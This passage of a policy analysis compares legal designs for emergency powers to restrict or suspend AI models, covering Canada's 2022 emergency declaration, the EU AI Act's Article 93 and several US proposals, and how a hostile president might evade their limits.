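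Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on 14 February 2022, after lorry drivers and other protesters against pandemic rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Police cleared the capital, and banks froze protesters' accounts without court orders. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on 21 February. The government ended the emergency two days later, before the Senate voted.

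In February 2023 the inquiry's head, Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the legal test. But in January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable, partly because other laws were available, and that some of the measures violated protesters' rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026.

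Canada's emergency law had nearly every limit that American reformers ask for, but those limits did not stop the government from declaring an emergency that courts later found unlawful. A majority of MPs supported the declaration, the emergency ended before the 30-day expiry, and the first court ruling came 23 months after the measures had ended. Still, the next government now knows that courts will enforce the requirement to try other laws first.

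That requirement would have made it difficult to hold back Fable 5 under the Canadian act. A public order emergency must also involve a threat such as espionage, sabotage or serious political violence, so the government would have had to connect the jailbreak to an actual plot.

### The European Union: no emergency required

The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose AI model without declaring an emergency. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate".

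A developer that ignores one of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision normally stays in force while the case is heard. No elected body votes on the restriction, and the act does not set an end date for it.

Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and close the matter. This procedure would have made clear what would happen if Anthropic broke the promises it made to officials in June.

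The European Commission could probably have opened a case over Fable 5, since the EU's AI Act covers risks to public security. Ending sales within a day would have been hard, because the Commission would normally have evaluated the model first. Any restriction would have applied to the European market and would not have affected Americans' access. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use that power.

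### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Who finds the facts | Duration | Court review | Legislative vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | Credible, acute threat | New agency, with independent validation | Temporary; lapses if the agency misses a deadline | Yes | None on each order |
| Atlantic Council | Broad, ongoing harm | CAISI | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | Yes, against published criteria | None; committees told within 48 hours |
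| Frazier (governors) | Objective, verifiable finding | Independent technical body | Fixed period | Not among his limits | Yes, within about 14 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | No limit | Afterwards | None; report to Congress |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Evaluators, then the Commerce Department and a judge | Depends on the judge's order | Before the hold | None reported |
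| California's proposal | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control | State officials | Until the danger passes | Afterwards | None reported |
| Senate draft (September) | Model judged unsafe | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Yes | None reported |
| Sanders–Casar bill | None; the pause is automatic | New federal department | Until rules exist, then until approval | Not in the sponsors' summary | None needed to continue the pause |
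| Britain, 2004 act | Emergency under way or about to begin | Ministers | 30 days, renewable | Afterwards | Both houses, within 7 days |
| Canada, 1988 act | National emergency that no other law can handle | Cabinet | 30 days for public order, renewable | Afterwards | Both houses; either can end it |
| EU AI Act | Restriction is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No limit | Afterwards | None |

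### What a hostile successor could evade

Even if Congress passed one of these laws, a later president who wanted to punish an AI developer for criticising him would find it easiest to bypass the law and send an export-control letter. British ministers made a similar choice in 2020, using the law with the weaker parliamentary check. Of the American proposals, only Anthropic's draft reportedly tries to prevent such a bypass, by barring other agencies from suspending a model.

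If a danger arose that Congress had not listed, such a bar would leave officials with no lawful way to stop the model until Congress acted. The bar might also interfere with sanctions on a foreign developer, which have a firmer legal basis than the June order. Congress could reduce both problems by limiting the bar to American developers and allowing a judge to approve a very short hold for an unlisted danger.

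If the president had to use the new law, he would next look at its definitions. The AI Kill Switch Act requires DHS to update each year, by rule, which companies and systems it covers. The president's appointees could lower the thresholds to include the developer, but the bill does not let them change the definition of an incident. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, they would need Congress to approve a new definition.

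A requirement for evidence would be harder for a president to get around, unless he controlled the people who assessed it. He could appoint a loyal CISA director or dismiss one who refused to sign. An evaluator outside the government is harder to replace, but Anthropic's draft would allow the developer to pay that evaluator. California's advisers suggested that state officials could assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire them. That would make evaluators less dependent on developers but give officials more influence over who is chosen.

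Time limits would restrain a president least. If he needed only a few weeks, he could achieve his aim before a 30-day order expired. He could also renew the order with slightly different evidence, since the Atlantic Council's proposal lets the officials who issued it decide on renewal. Congress could instead require every order to lapse after, say, seven days unless Congress passed a law extending it. Under *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can't end an order on its own, but it can still create a power that expires. A president with a loyal majority could still get an extension, as Trudeau's government got its vote.

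Requiring a judge to review a hold before it takes effect would be the hardest limit for a president to evade, because federal judges serve for life and a president cannot fire them. The president might still win by showing the judge secret evidence that the developer had no chance to answer, so the law would need to let a lawyer with a security clearance see it on the developer's behalf.

An official could also informally ask a developer to delay its own model. None of these proposals clearly covers such requests, and a new power to stop a model could make them more effective. In June, OpenAI had room to doubt that the government could legally block GPT-5.6, but a developer would have less reason to resist if a statute plainly allowed a shutdown. Congress could require officials to record every request for a delay and report it within a few days, which would not forbid informal pressure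 but would make it harder to hide.

A later Congress could repeal any of these limits with the president's signature, though 41 senators can usually block a bill. It could also undermine them less visibly by refusing to fund the evaluators. Under Rasser's rule, an order without a validated finding would lapse, so an understaffed agency could not keep a model offline. The same shortage would leave the secretary's order in force under the AI Kill Switch Act, because an unanswered request for reconsideration counts as refused.
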